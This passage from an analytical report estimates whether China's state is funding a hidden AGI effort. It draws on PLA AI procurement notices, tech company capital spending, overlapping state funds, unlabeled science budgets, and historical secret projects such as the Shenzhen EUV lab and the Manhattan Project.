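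The method counts a warship and a piece of software as one contract each, so it overestimates AI spending if AI contracts are smaller than average. The estimate also depends on which buyers are included. State defence companies, research institutes and other bodies outside the PLA's main service branches awarded about 80 percent of the public contracts. Within the branches, about one contract in 20 involved AI, and applying that share to the equipment budget would give $4.3 billion.

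Fedasiuk and colleagues call their estimate a floor because the largest AI projects are probably secret and because research spending is separate. Both points are reasonable, but the calculation is rough, so the true figure could still be lower.

### Military AI contracts in 2023 and 2024

McFaul and colleagues found far more contracts, though not noticeably larger ones.

| | April to November 2020 | January 2023 to December 2024 |
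|---|---|---|
| AI award notices | 343 | 2,857 |
| Notices with a price | 205 | 2,090 |
| Total of listed prices | about $49 million | $535.5 million |
| Average listed price | $240,000 | about $256,000 |
| Suppliers | 273 | 1,560 |

The two periods are not directly comparable, because the later study covers three times as many months and uses a broader definition that includes virtual reality and data collection. Within the later study, notices rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the paper reports the increase as 16 percent. Their listed value rose 12.5 percent. This looks like steady growth rather than the sudden jump that a crash program might cause.

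The PLA's priced AI contracts over two years cost little by the standards of frontier AI. China Mobile alone paid more than twice their total for its DeepSeek shares in autumn 2026.

The contracts were also spread across many suppliers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won the most, with 92, followed by the state electronics company CETC with 90. Since the largest supplier had about 3 percent of the contracts, the Herfindahl index by number of contracts cannot exceed about 0.03. Spending was more concentrated, as contracts with state-owned companies averaged about $747,000, more than four times the average for private firms or research institutions.

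Private firms were nevertheless common. Among the 338 suppliers with at least two contracts, 243 reported no state ownership, and they won 764 contracts in total. Of these firms, iFlytek Digital won the most contracts, with 20, including one for speech processing and translation. Spreading contracts this widely suits a military that wants to try many products from a commercial industry, but it would be an odd way to organise one central AI project.

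### What the PLA has asked for

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied the PLA's requests to suppliers rather than award notices, which contain little detail about how a product should work. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, about three for every award in the earlier CSET study. Some requests may concern the same purchase at different stages, and others may never have led to a purchase, so treating requests as purchases could exaggerate the PLA's buying several times over.

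The requests covered tools for supporting commanders' decisions, finding submarines, tracking satellites, translating foreign documents, and making or detecting fake videos. One security system was to include more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by use, because many were vague or covered several tasks. The 2020 contracts were counted by use, and 121 concerned autonomous vehicles, 63 intelligence and surveillance, 38 maintenance and logistics, and 29 information and electronic warfare.

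Many of the 2023 and 2024 requests had small budgets and gave suppliers only three to six months. Thousands of separate short deadlines suggest trials of existing technology, although a deadline can also be a sign of a crash program. Training a new frontier model would need a large budget and a team that stayed together for much longer.

Later notices show the PLA adopting commercial language models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes an investigation of military purchasing records by two US House committees. In an October 2024 notice, the PLA requested models from the Chinese developer Zhipu to run on an office network. In a July 2026 notice, it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where staff practise attacks on computer systems. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) also lists medical records and software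 development as uses.

A contract that specifies DeepSeek's models may not pay DeepSeek anything, because the company lets suppliers download a model, build it into a product and keep the whole fee. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that private firms, not state-owned ones, won most of the PLA contracts for tools that use DeepSeek's models. These contracts are good evidence that the PLA finds the models useful, but not that it is funding DeepSeek's research.

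### Civilian models and state companies' servers

Civilian purchases of large language models rose sharply in 2024. Jiang (2024), in *China's public sector accelerates AI adoption in 2024*, counted 81 public contracts involving these models in the first half of that year, up from one in the same period of 2023. Almost any increase from one contract would look large, but the timing suggests that public bodies were waiting for usable products.

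Baidu's cloud business won the most large-model tenders in 2025, by both number and value, according to data cited in Wallstreetcn's *Baidu AI Cloud's revenue will reach 30 billion yuan by 2025* (2026). The ranking shows who was selling to these buyers, but without a total it doesn't show how much the buyers spent.

Individual contracts can be as small as the military's. ITBear's *金融智能体招投标新动向* (2026) reports that Fudian Bank, a regional lender, paid 1.4 million yuan (about $200,000) for an AI assistant for writing due-diligence reports. Banks buy such tools to save staff time.

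State companies spend much more on servers. Yicai reports that one supplier won over 300 million yuan of server orders from State Grid, the national power company, in September 2026. That is more than 150 times the average military AI contract, but the business that won the orders makes general-purpose servers, and State Grid bought them for its digital systems. Counting every server order as AI spending would greatly overstate the state's AI effort.

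The state telecom operators buy AI servers on an even larger scale. In 2024 China Mobile held a tender for 7,994 of them, worth about 19 billion yuan, or about five times the total value of all the priced military AI contracts of 2023 and 2024. Such tenders often set prices and quantities for orders that the operator's subsidiaries place later, so the amount awarded can exceed what has been delivered so far. These tenders also cover only part of an operator's total investment.

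China Mobile wanted these servers to train AI models, so the tender is more relevant to AGI than a contract for translation glasses. But like the Longgang district's tender for AI servers, it doesn't show who will use them.

### What the visible record leaves out

Nearly all the military purchases described above were for tools the buyer could use soon. They are good evidence of what the PLA buys publicly, but a crash program might buy almost nothing publicly. A private laboratory such as DeepSeek can order servers without publishing a tender, even if it uses state money. The thousands of small contracts would probably exist with or without an AGI program, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

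The PLA hides some purchases even on its own portal. About a quarter of the notices in the 2020 sample were confidential or secret. The share was 52 percent for statements of military requirements, but only 12 percent for awards. Either the PLA is more secretive about its needs than its purchases, or it often buys secret items without publishing an award. The second possibility is more worrying for an analyst, because a count of awards would miss those purchases.

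Large projects are especially likely to be missing from public notices. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, which the PLA certainly buys. If the notices omit missiles and warships, they could also omit a billion-dollar AI project. The small average contract therefore reflects only the purchases the PLA is willing to advertise, and may be a poor guide to the size of its largest ones.

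McFaul and colleagues also had no price for 767 contracts. If these cost the same on average as the others, they would add $197 million and bring the two-year total to about $730 million. If they cost ten times as much, the total would be about $2.5 billion. Prices were missing from 36 percent of research institutions' contracts, compared with about 21 percent of companies' contracts, so adding up the known prices undercounts research more than other purchases. The hidden part of the science budget would add to these totals.

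The keywords that McFaul and colleagues used include the Chinese terms for "strong AI" and "general intelligence". Counting the contracts in these datasets that match those terms, and reading each one, would test the PLA's interest in AGI far more directly than counting everything related to AI. This search would still find only projects that the buyer had labelled openly.

### How to read a sudden fall in notices

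A sudden fall in the number of public AI procurement notices could mean that China had moved its AI work into a secret program, but it could also mean that the PLA was buying less, a website had blocked foreign visitors, or a scraping program had stopped working. CSET's records lack a set of contracts from January to April 2023, and anyone who overlooked this gap would see a false surge in buying that May.

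Corruption inquiries can also slow purchasing. AsiaOne's *China seeks public tips on procurement violations in elite Rocket Force* (2026) reports that in August the military asked the public, through its procurement portal, for information about wrongdoing in the force that runs China's missiles. Officers who fear investigation may delay ordinary purchases as well as AI ones.

Comparing AI notices with the total from the same source helps show whether a change is specific to AI. Suppose the PLA usually publishes 5,000 notices a month, of which 100 concern AI, and the AI notices fall to 40. If the total has fallen to 2,000, AI's share is still 2 percent, and the cause probably has nothing to do with AI. If the total is still close to 5,000, something has changed for AI in particular.

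| What the analyst sees | More likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All notices disappear on one date | Blocked access or a broken scraper |
| One service branch publishes much less of everything | A corruption inquiry or reorganisation |
| AI requests continue but awards stop | Secrecy about suppliers, perhaps to protect them from sanctions |
| Only AI notices fall, across many branches | New secrecy rules for AI, or less buying |

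Even the last pattern would be weak evidence of an AGI program, because the PLA also has reason to hide drones and targeting software. The evidence would be stronger if notices for large computing purchases and general-purpose models disappeared while those for translation tools and security cameras continued.

Analysts also need to distinguish old notices that disappear from new ones that are never published. Probasco and colleagues report that the requests they studied are no longer online. But the House committees cited a notice from July 2026, so the PLA had not stopped publishing AI requests altogether. Saved copies let analysts make this distinction. CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* preserves the 343 notices from 2020, so later researchers can check them even if the originals have disappeared.

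## Capital spending by Chinese technology companies

Alibaba's capital spending was about $7.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 14 times the total listed value of the military AI contracts CSET found for 2023 and 2024. Private companies can buy servers without publishing a tender, so their accounts are the best public record of this spending.

### What capex counts and what escapes it

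Chinese technology companies' capital spending covers more than AI. Eastmoney's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500%* (2026) lists land-use rights, office parks and intellectual property in Tencent's total, alongside data centres. Wallstreetcn reports that Goldman Sachs estimates AI investment by subtracting what companies spent in 2022, before the AI boom. This method is crude, since a growing company might have built more offices anyway, but it is better than counting all capital spending as AI investment.

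Tencent recorded 81.4 billion yuan of capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 but paid out 65.1 billion, according to *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (郑, 2026). Such totals can differ because a company may receive servers before paying for them, or pay for them long before they arrive.

A company's capex mostly excludes the computing power it rents. Suppose a Chinese company needs servers worth 1 billion yuan. If it buys them, its capex rises by 1 billion yuan at once. If it rents them from a data-centre operator in Malaysia for 300 million yuan a year, the operator records the capex and the Chinese company records a running cost or a lease. By contrast, capex includes data centres that the company owns abroad, even though the machines are not in China.

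EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop restricted users from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in overseas data centres. If the rule works, Chinese companies will need to replace rented chips with chips they own. Their reported capital spending could then rise while their computing power falls.

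ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a private company and publishes no accounts, so outsiders know its spending only from press reports citing unnamed sources. These reports often describe plans still under discussion. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with the spending that Tencent itself publishes.

### The figures for 2026

| Company | Latest spending | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan in the third quarter | 380 billion yuan over three years, announced in 2025; heaviest spending in 2027 and early 2028 |
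| Tencent | 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter; 166.2 billion in nine months | Payments to stay near their peak through 2027 |
| Baidu | Part of a joint 126 billion yuan with Alibaba and Tencent in the second quarter | No separate figure found |
| ByteDance | No published accounts | Up to $70 billion in 2026 and perhaps $100 billion in 2027, by press reports |
| Three state telecom operators | No joint AI figure found for 2026 | Would help run most centres under the draft 2-trillion-yuan plan |

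Alibaba is spending much faster than it promised. Its 2025 plan works out at about 127 billion yuan a year, but 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, puts the company's capex at more than 118 billion yuan in the six months from April to September 2026. Some of that may fall outside the plan, which covers cloud and AI infrastructure. Third-quarter capex was 60 percent higher than a year earlier, partly because chip components cost more, so the company's computing power probably grew by less than 60 percent.

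In November, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032, because governments were changing their rules on computing power. 财新网 reports that Alibaba expects its own chip unit to supply most of its new AI computing power after 2027.

Tencent's third-quarter capex was more than six times the figure a year earlier, when spending was unusually low at 13 billion yuan. The nine-month total, a fairer measure, rose by 179 percent.

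The investment bank Jefferies, as reported by 金融界, gives only a combined figure of 126 billion yuan for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. 李's *阿里Q2营收同比增9%略超预期* gives 67.7 billion yuan for Alibaba, which leaves about 58 billion yuan for Tencent and Baidu together.

ByteDance's reported spending plans grew quickly during the year. In May, Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that the company had increased its planned capital spending for 2026 by at least that much. By September it was considering spending up to $70 billion, more than double its 2025 spending, according to Bianews' *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026). ByteDance may end up spending much less than $70 billion.

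Estimates from 2025 look small next to these figures. China Banking News reported that researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University expected Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, the three telecom operators and other leading technology companies to invest 490 billion yuan in AI that year, up from about 310 billion in 2024. In 2026, nine months of Tencent's capex and six months of Alibaba's already total 284 billion yuan. If ByteDance does spend $70 billion, it will add about 470 billion yuan, nearly as much as the estimate for all the companies in 2025.

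### The gap with American companies

American companies have also raised their plans. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* put the announced AI spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for 2026. By September, expected spending was up to $725 billion. Goldman expects the five largest American cloud companies, these four and Oracle, to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to Eastmoney's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026).

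Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, projects that Chinese AI capital spending will double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026 and pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. It estimates that China's AI buildout is 15 to 20 percent the size of the American one.

That percentage depends on which companies Rhodium counted. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) describes the sample as 13 listed companies, which would exclude ByteDance. Adding $70 billion for ByteDance would raise the Chinese total to $209 billion, or 29 percent of the four American companies' $725 billion. But at their third-quarter rate, Alibaba and Tencent would spend only about 530 billion yuan in a year. The other 11 companies would have to spend the remaining 400 billion, which is a lot given their smaller size. The sample may therefore include the telecom operators, or Rhodium may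 have counted ByteDance.

The American total also needs adjusting, because some of the $794 billion of capex that analysts usually quote for the big cloud companies in 2026 goes abroad and some has nothing to do with AI. Goldman estimates that AI investment inside the United States will be $581 billion that year. Whichever figures one uses, American companies are spending several times as much as Chinese ones.

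### How much of the spending is the state's

Published estimates of Chinese AI capital spending rarely separate state from company spending. A Goldman note that Wallstreetcn summarised in 2026 comes closest to doing so. Goldman expected Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu to spend about $100 billion that year, against more than $750 billion for five American companies. Yet by mid-2025 China's data-centre capacity had reached 60 percent of America's. Goldman attributes the mismatch to lower building costs in China and the government's large role in AI investment, citing as an example the plan to invest 2 trillion yuan in a national computing network between 2026 and 2030.

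The summary gives no percentage for the state, but the plan allows a rough estimate. If the plan's average of $59 billion a year is added to the four companies' $100 billion, the state's share would be 37 percent. 智通财经's *美银：预计2026至2030年中国AI基础设施资本开支达1.5万亿美元* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects $1.5 trillion of capital spending on AI infrastructure in China over the same five years as the plan. If that includes the whole state plan, the state's share is lower, at about 20 percent.

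Neither percentage is a measurement. The plan was still a draft when the press reported it, and not all of its money would come from the state. Goldman also compares capacity that China built over many years with capex for a single year. Much of that capacity is in ordinary data centres, where equipment costs far less than in AI data centres, so China could have plenty of data centres and low AI capex without any hidden state spending.

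The answer also depends on what counts as state spending. If China Mobile buys servers with income from phone bills, the buyer is state-owned but no tax money is involved. If a city's financing company builds a data centre and Alibaba rents it, the city borrows the money and Alibaba decides what to run. A useful estimate would include who chose the project, who paid and who controls the chips, because only the choice of project and control of the chips bear directly on whether the state is running an AGI effort.

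### Testing the budget method on the United States

The United States is a test case for how well public budgets reveal an AGI effort, because its companies' later spending is known. The fiscal 2020 federal budget request included $654 million for civilian AI research and another $319 million for AI work under other headings. An analyst in Beijing who found both figures would have counted less than $1 billion, spread across many agencies, and might have concluded that Americans had little interest in AGI.

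Spending on civilian AI research had grown to $2.8 billion by fiscal 2025, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025). American capital spending on AI was on course to exceed $320 billion that year, more than 100 times as much. Brookings describes the companies as hoping to build systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. The analyst would have learned more from company announcements. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI alone had reached $14 billion by early 2025, according to ChinaTalk.

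Washington wasn't running a crash program for AGI in 2020, and the small civilian budget was consistent with that. But the budget would have misled the analyst about American companies, because it couldn't show that they would soon start racing to build AGI with their own money.

The same could be true of China. Recorded Future estimates, with low confidence, that China's central government spends several billion dollars a year on AI research, roughly as much as the American civilian budget for AI research. If China's budget shows no sign of a large AGI effort, that is therefore some evidence against a state program funded through the budget, but almost no evidence about what ByteDance or DeepSeek is trying to build.

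A Chinese company's spending is not proof of a state program either. Wu has said that Alibaba's ultimate goal is AGI, but he gave a commercial reason that an American executive could also give shareholders. In remarks quoted by ChinaTalk, he argued that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so a company that achieved AGI would create the world's largest industry.

One successful test is weak evidence, and Beijing has more power than Washington to take over a private effort once it exists. Company capital spending is therefore better evidence of what the Chinese state could use in a future AGI program than of what it wants now.

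### Signs that the state is directing the money

A state can direct a company's spending without paying for it, for example by deciding which chips the company may buy. Brookings reports that after the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, China limited imports of them to favour its own chip industry. Like the order to remove foreign chips from state-funded data centres, this is good evidence that the state is directing spending towards chip self-sufficiency, but not that it is prioritising AGI.

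Purchases of Chinese chips are harder to interpret. According to Feng, ByteDance is spending a larger share of its budget on them, partly to respond to Beijing's call and partly to protect itself from geopolitical risk. American restrictions also push companies to buy Chinese chips. Obedience would be clearer if a company bought them when it could legally and safely have bought better foreign chips at a similar price.

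The state can also direct companies through loans. If the government guaranteed a company's debts, lenders would charge less interest than its finances justified, or would lend when private banks had refused. ByteDance's latest loan doesn't fit that description. 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, reports that the American banks Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated it, and that lenders were so willing that ByteDance raised the amount from $20 billion to $29.6 billion. The rate, 0.68 percentage points above a standard dollar benchmark, is among the lowest for a Chinese technology company.

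ByteDance's profits are enough to explain that rate. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* relies on three people who knew the results. If ByteDance earned the same profit in the second half, its annual profit plus the loan would total almost exactly $70 billion. Profit is not the same as available cash, and the loan is reportedly for general corporate purposes, but the total suggests that ByteDance could pay for even its largest reported plan without state money. Alibaba sold new shares in August to raise 80 billion Hong Kong dollars for AI.

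If Beijing ordered Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to lend most of their chips to one laboratory, or to train one model together, that would be much stronger evidence of a crash program than high capital spending. The companies' accounts could then show a large transfer of equipment to a joint venture, or a sudden rise in computing sales to one customer. Nothing like this has become public. Alibaba and Tencent are instead releasing competing models and selling competing office assistants.

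### Low belief or too few chips

In ChinaTalk's staged debate of early 2025, the Skeptic used capital spending to argue that China did not take AGI seriously. Alibaba planned to spend $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon had spent $77.8 billion in 2024. The Believer replied that Chinese companies could not spend more because American export controls limited the chips they could buy. The Skeptic then pointed to estimates that China had added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. Those chips were scattered across small and often underused sites, which the Skeptic took as a sign that nobody with money believed in AGI enough to bring them together.

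Events since then have weakened the Skeptic's case about the amount of spending. Jefferies found that Chinese cloud companies' capex equalled 111 percent of their cloud revenue over the four quarters to mid-2026, close to the 119 percent for American companies. Chinese companies spend less in total largely because their businesses are smaller. However, their capex grew more slowly over those four quarters, by 30 percent compared with 76 percent for American companies.

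The November rule on overseas computing gave a more direct test of whether weak belief in AGI was holding spending back. If it was, losing access to some foreign chips should have made little difference. Within days, however, Alibaba said it might lower its long-term targets, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company's next model might take longer to arrive. Executives have a reason to blame Washington for bad news, but their explanation is believable because both companies had been spending heavily before the rule.

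Money is a third limit. Very large clusters may cost too much for Chinese companies, though the Skeptic took the lack of investors willing to pay for them as a sign of low belief. Stan quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Rhodium found that the revenue of Chinese companies' AI labs would cover less than 8 percent of their AI capex in 2026. Logan Wright, who co-wrote its report, expects a lack of finance to matter more than chips in the long run. In the third quarter, Alibaba spent 34.5 billion yuan more cash than its business brought in. A company in that position could believe completely in AGI and still be unable to match Microsoft's spending.

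The Skeptic's point about scattered chips has held up better. Companies' confidence that AI will make money is enough to explain most of the new spending, even if they don't believe in AGI. Tencent says its data centres are mainly for new AI businesses, and will both train models and run them for customers. Lau thinks Chinese chips can already run models for customers, while the shortage of advanced chips mostly hurts training. Company accounts don't separate the two uses, so rising capital spending could mean larger training runs or more people using a chatbot.

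Better Chinese chips may help to show whether export controls explain the lack of an AGI race. Wu said in November that domestic computing power was developing faster than Alibaba had expected, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*. If the shortage eases and companies can still raise money, those that believe AGI is near should put many more chips into training their largest models. If they use nearly all the new chips to serve customers instead, it will be much harder to blame export controls.

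## What opaque accounts can hide or count twice

Adding up all the funds, bonds, loans and company budgets described so far would not give an accurate total for Chinese spending on AI. The sum would be enormous, but it would count some money several times, because Chinese state institutions finance one another, and it would leave out whatever the government keeps secret.

### The same yuan in several announcements

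Nearly all of the National AI Fund's 60 billion yuan came from the Big Fund's third phase, which has 344 billion. Together, the two have about 344 billion yuan. Adding their reported sizes gives 404 billion because it counts most of the AI fund's money twice.

Six large state banks promised about 114 billion yuan of the third phase's capital, so adding a list of bank support for the chip industry to the fund's total would count that money twice. Sub-funds can cause the same problem. If the National AI Fund put 6 billion yuan into a new robotics fund and private investors added 4 billion, adding the two funds' totals together would count the 6 billion twice.

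| Announcement | Amount (billion yuan) | Already counted | New money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, third phase | 344 | 0 | 344 |
| State banks' support for chips | 114 | 114 | 0 |
| National AI Fund | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Robotics fund (assumed) | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| **Total** | **528** | **180** | **348** |

The announcements exceed the real money by about half. When accountants combine the accounts of a parent company and its subsidiaries, they avoid double counting by subtracting whatever one member of the group received from another. An analyst can do the same with funds, but only after finding out who invested in each one.

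Targets inflate the total further, because a fund with several levels can announce the sum it hopes all the levels will raise. Acharya and Arnold cite a three-level fund in Hubei that aimed to attract 1 trillion yuan. The province's entire output in 2016 was 3.2 trillion. A fund in Xinjiang promised "trillions", although the region's annual output was below 1 trillion. Shanghai's AI fund had a target of about 100 billion yuan but began work in 2019 with a tenth of that.

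Acharya and Arnold also estimated how much of the announced money could have reached AI companies in a single year. They found 48 guidance funds that could plausibly invest in AI, with combined targets of $628 billion. Chinese guidance funds as a whole had raised at most a third of their targets, which would leave these 48 with at most $209 billion. If they had invested a fifth of that in 2018, matching the Big Fund's pace, they would have spent about $40 billion. Most of the funds covered many industries, so Acharya and Arnold assumed that 5 to 20 percent of the spending went to AI. The result was $2 to $8 billion, at most 1.3 percent of the announced targets, and they thought even that was probably too high.

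China's four government budgets also overlap. *Making Sense of China's Government Budget*, from the ChinaPower project at CSIS, a Washington research institute, shows how money moves between them. In 2025 the budget for state companies was due to collect 632.8 billion yuan and transfer 355.9 billion of it to the main budget. Adding the state-company budget's income to the main budget's spending would count that 355.9 billion twice.

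### Science spending without a label

In the national science accounts for 2018, Acharya and Arnold could match 523.9 billion yuan of science and technology spending to specific line items. The other 308.8 billion, or 37 percent of the total, had no description.

Acharya and Arnold presumed that some of the 2018 gap was military because an earlier study had found a similar gap. In a 2014 article in *Science*, Yutao Sun and Cong Cao attributed 105.9 billion yuan of undisclosed central science spending in 2011 to defence agencies and estimated that 57.5 percent of it was for research and development. Acharya and Arnold rounded that share to 60 percent and applied it to the whole 2018 gap, which gave an upper limit of about 185 billion yuan for military research. They considered it highly unlikely that the entire gap was military.

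This reasoning makes sense for central spending, because the central government pays for nearly all of the official military budget. But most of the gap was probably local. A note in the paper divides the gap into 88 billion yuan of central money and 300 billion of local money, but these add up to 388 billion, and the gap was 308.8 billion. If the central figure is right, the local part was about 221 billion. Acharya and Arnold suspected that some of the local part was for defence too, because the central part had shrunk since 2011 and they doubted that military research had. But cities also use science money to subsidise companies and science parks, which could explain much of the local gap without any secret research.

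Nobody seems to have published the same calculation for a recent year. The finance ministry released its detailed 2018 accounts in July 2019, so an analyst could look for the equivalent table for 2025 and repeat the subtraction. Until then, the old percentages allow only a rough estimate. Liu gives national science spending in 2025 as 1,206.2 billion yuan, so if 37 percent still had no label, about 447 billion yuan would be unlabeled.

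The central part matters more for a national program. Central science spending was just over 300 billion yuan in 2018, so the 88 billion was at most 29 percent of it. The same share of the 2026 budget would be about 125 billion yuan.

Chen (2026), in *China's Science Spending to Top USD58 Billion for First Time This Year*, reports that the 2026 budget allocates 116.9 billion yuan to basic research, up 16.3 percent, and 156.9 billion to applied research, down 13.3 percent. That leaves 152.6 billion for everything else. The published growth rates imply that this remainder was about 106 billion in 2025, so it is due to rise by some 46 billion yuan, or 44 percent. The increase is worth checking, but unlike the 2018 gap, the remainder includes ordinary items such as administration, and the ministry's full tables may itemise much of it.

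The cause may well be innocent. The ministry told Chen that applied research fell because 2025 was the last year of a five-year plan and officials were still settling some projects for the next one. Money for those projects might be listed under another heading for now. Still, this remainder is growing faster than the budget as a whole, and it is the best place to start looking for a new secret program in the science budget.

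### Whether a frontier AI effort would fit

A one-gigawatt data centre is a reasonable test because it could train a frontier model and is unlikely to be funded without a deliberate decision. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 to $60 billion, including chips. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein put the cost nearer $35 billion. At 6.9 yuan to the dollar, the full range is about 240 to 415 billion yuan, or 80 to 138 billion a year over three years of construction.

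The cost in China could fall outside this range. Buildings are cheaper there, but advanced foreign chips can be far more expensive. The eight-chip Nvidia servers that DeepSeek was pricing this year cost about 19 million yuan each. A gigawatt would power about 57,000 of them if each drew 17.5 kilowatts with cooling, and together they would cost more than 1 trillion yuan. The estimate below assumes the state could get chips at roughly American prices.

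| Possible hiding place | Size (billion yuan a year) | Share that one gigawatt would take |
|---|---|---|
| Central science spending without a label (estimate) | 125 | 64–110% |
| All science spending without a label (estimate) | 447 | 18–31% |
| Military spending outside the official budget (estimate) | 668 | 12–21% |
| Ultra-long treasury bonds for major projects, 2026 | 800 | 10–17% |
| Official defence budget, 2026 | 1,910 | 4–7% |

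The third row assumes that military spending is 35 percent above the official budget, the middle of a range discussed below. Adding the rows together would repeat the double counting described above, because secret military research in the science accounts is presumably also part of the extra military spending.

Most of these accounts are large enough to hold the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, but their money is already being spent on other things, so a new program would need new money or cuts elsewhere. The whole 46-billion-yuan rise in the science remainder would cover only a third to three fifths of a year's cost. The official defence budget is due to grow by about 125 billion yuan in 2026. Paying for the data centre from that budget would use up most or all of the increase and leave the armed forces little extra for ships, missiles and pay.

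The treasury bonds look like the easiest source of hidden funding, because the central government controls them and the published lists group many kinds of project together. The government could hide an allocation of 100 billion yuan there under a vague name such as "computing infrastructure", although the provinces and ministries that lost money to it would notice.

China's accounts are opaque enough to hide one very large data centre for a few years, but not a state program as expensive as the American AI industry. Building ten gigawatts at the same pace would take between 42 and 72 percent of the official defence budget. The $725 billion that Bloomberg expects American companies to spend on AI in 2026 is about 5 trillion yuan, more than two and a half times that budget. Even for a single site, China would also have to conceal the chips and power supply, which may be harder than concealing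 the spending.

### The secret project in Shenzhen

China has recently run a concentrated secret technology project. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a laboratory in Shenzhen that built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the smallest circuits on chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells these machines. The team finished the prototype in early 2025, and it generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

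The project has most of the features of a crash program. According to people who knew about it, the government set a target of working chips by 2028, and Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. Former ASML engineers worked under false names and had identity cards in those names. Huawei employees on chip teams often slept at work and could not go home during the week.

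Reuters gives no budget for the project, and no public financial record seems to have revealed it beforehand. But some records did point towards the goal. Government policy documents show that a recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered foreign-based chip experts signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan. In March 2025 an optics institute in Changchun, which had helped get the prototype working, advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers and grants of up to 4 million yuan. A team in Shanghai led by ASML's former head of light-source technology filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

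These public clues are much easier to recognise now that insiders have described the project. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, which seems to date from a few months before the Reuters report, noted that the Big Fund's third phase had prioritised chipmaking equipment and mentioned an announcement of $43 billion for EUV development. It took that spending as a sign of waste and concluded that EUV remained "firmly out of reach".

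That conclusion was partly right, since a crude prototype is a long way from a machine that can make chips in volume. But analysts knew about the large sums and still missed the project. CSIS focused mostly on a different machine in Hangzhou, which local officials had advertised heavily and which is too slow for mass production. Officials had good reason to publicise a modest success and keep quiet about the more important one. The $43 billion is close to the third phase's entire $47.5 billion, so some or all of it may be the same money under another name.

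The Shenzhen project may also have cost too little to stand out in the accounts. If it employed 5,000 engineers at an assumed cost of 1 million yuan each per year, their pay would total 5 billion yuan, about 1.3 percent of the 387.7 billion yuan that China's Ministry of Finance reports for central science spending in 2025. Parts and buildings would add to that, but a gigawatt data centre would still cost many times as much. The case is strong evidence that China can hide people and laboratories, but weaker evidence that it could hide a giant computing site.

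The Shenzhen case should also change how much analysts infer from a missing budget line. In the earlier example, finding no named AGI line lowered the probability of a crash program from 10 to about 8 percent, assuming a 70 percent chance that a real program would leave no such line. After Shenzhen, an analyst might raise the 70 percent to 90, and finding no line would then lower the probability only to 9.5 percent. But the case gives little reason to go above 10 percent, because a state that can keep a chip project secret may not have an AGI project to hide.

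### How the Manhattan Project hid its money

The United States hid a larger program during the Second World War. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, less than 1 percent of what the country spent on the war. Some of its first money came from funds that President Roosevelt could spend without explaining how. The Army later requested money for it under general budget headings for engineering and production. A few congressional leaders learned the project's purpose in 1944 and helped get its funding approved without debate. When a Senate committee under Harry Truman began asking about one of the sites, the secretary of war asked Truman to stop, and Truman agreed.

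A foreign analyst reading American budgets would have had little chance of finding the atomic bomb project. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov found a better clue in 1942, when he noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A similar clue for AI might be that a group of leading researchers stopped publishing and left their companies at about the same time.

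### What military budgets teach about hidden spending

Analysts have spent decades estimating military budgets that governments would not explain. The CIA's main method for the Soviet Union was to ignore the published total and build its own from the bottom up. It counted the ships, aircraft, missiles and troops it could observe, estimated the cost of each, and added the results:

spending = (quantity₁ × unit cost₁) + (quantity₂ × unit cost₂) + …

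Analysts can apply this building-block method to AI without access to Chinese accounts. Suppose satellite pictures of a site's power lines and cooling equipment suggest that it draws 300 megawatts. At $35 to $60 billion per gigawatt, the site would cost about $10.5 to $18 billion. If published records account for only 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion), the rest of the money is coming from a source those records don't show.

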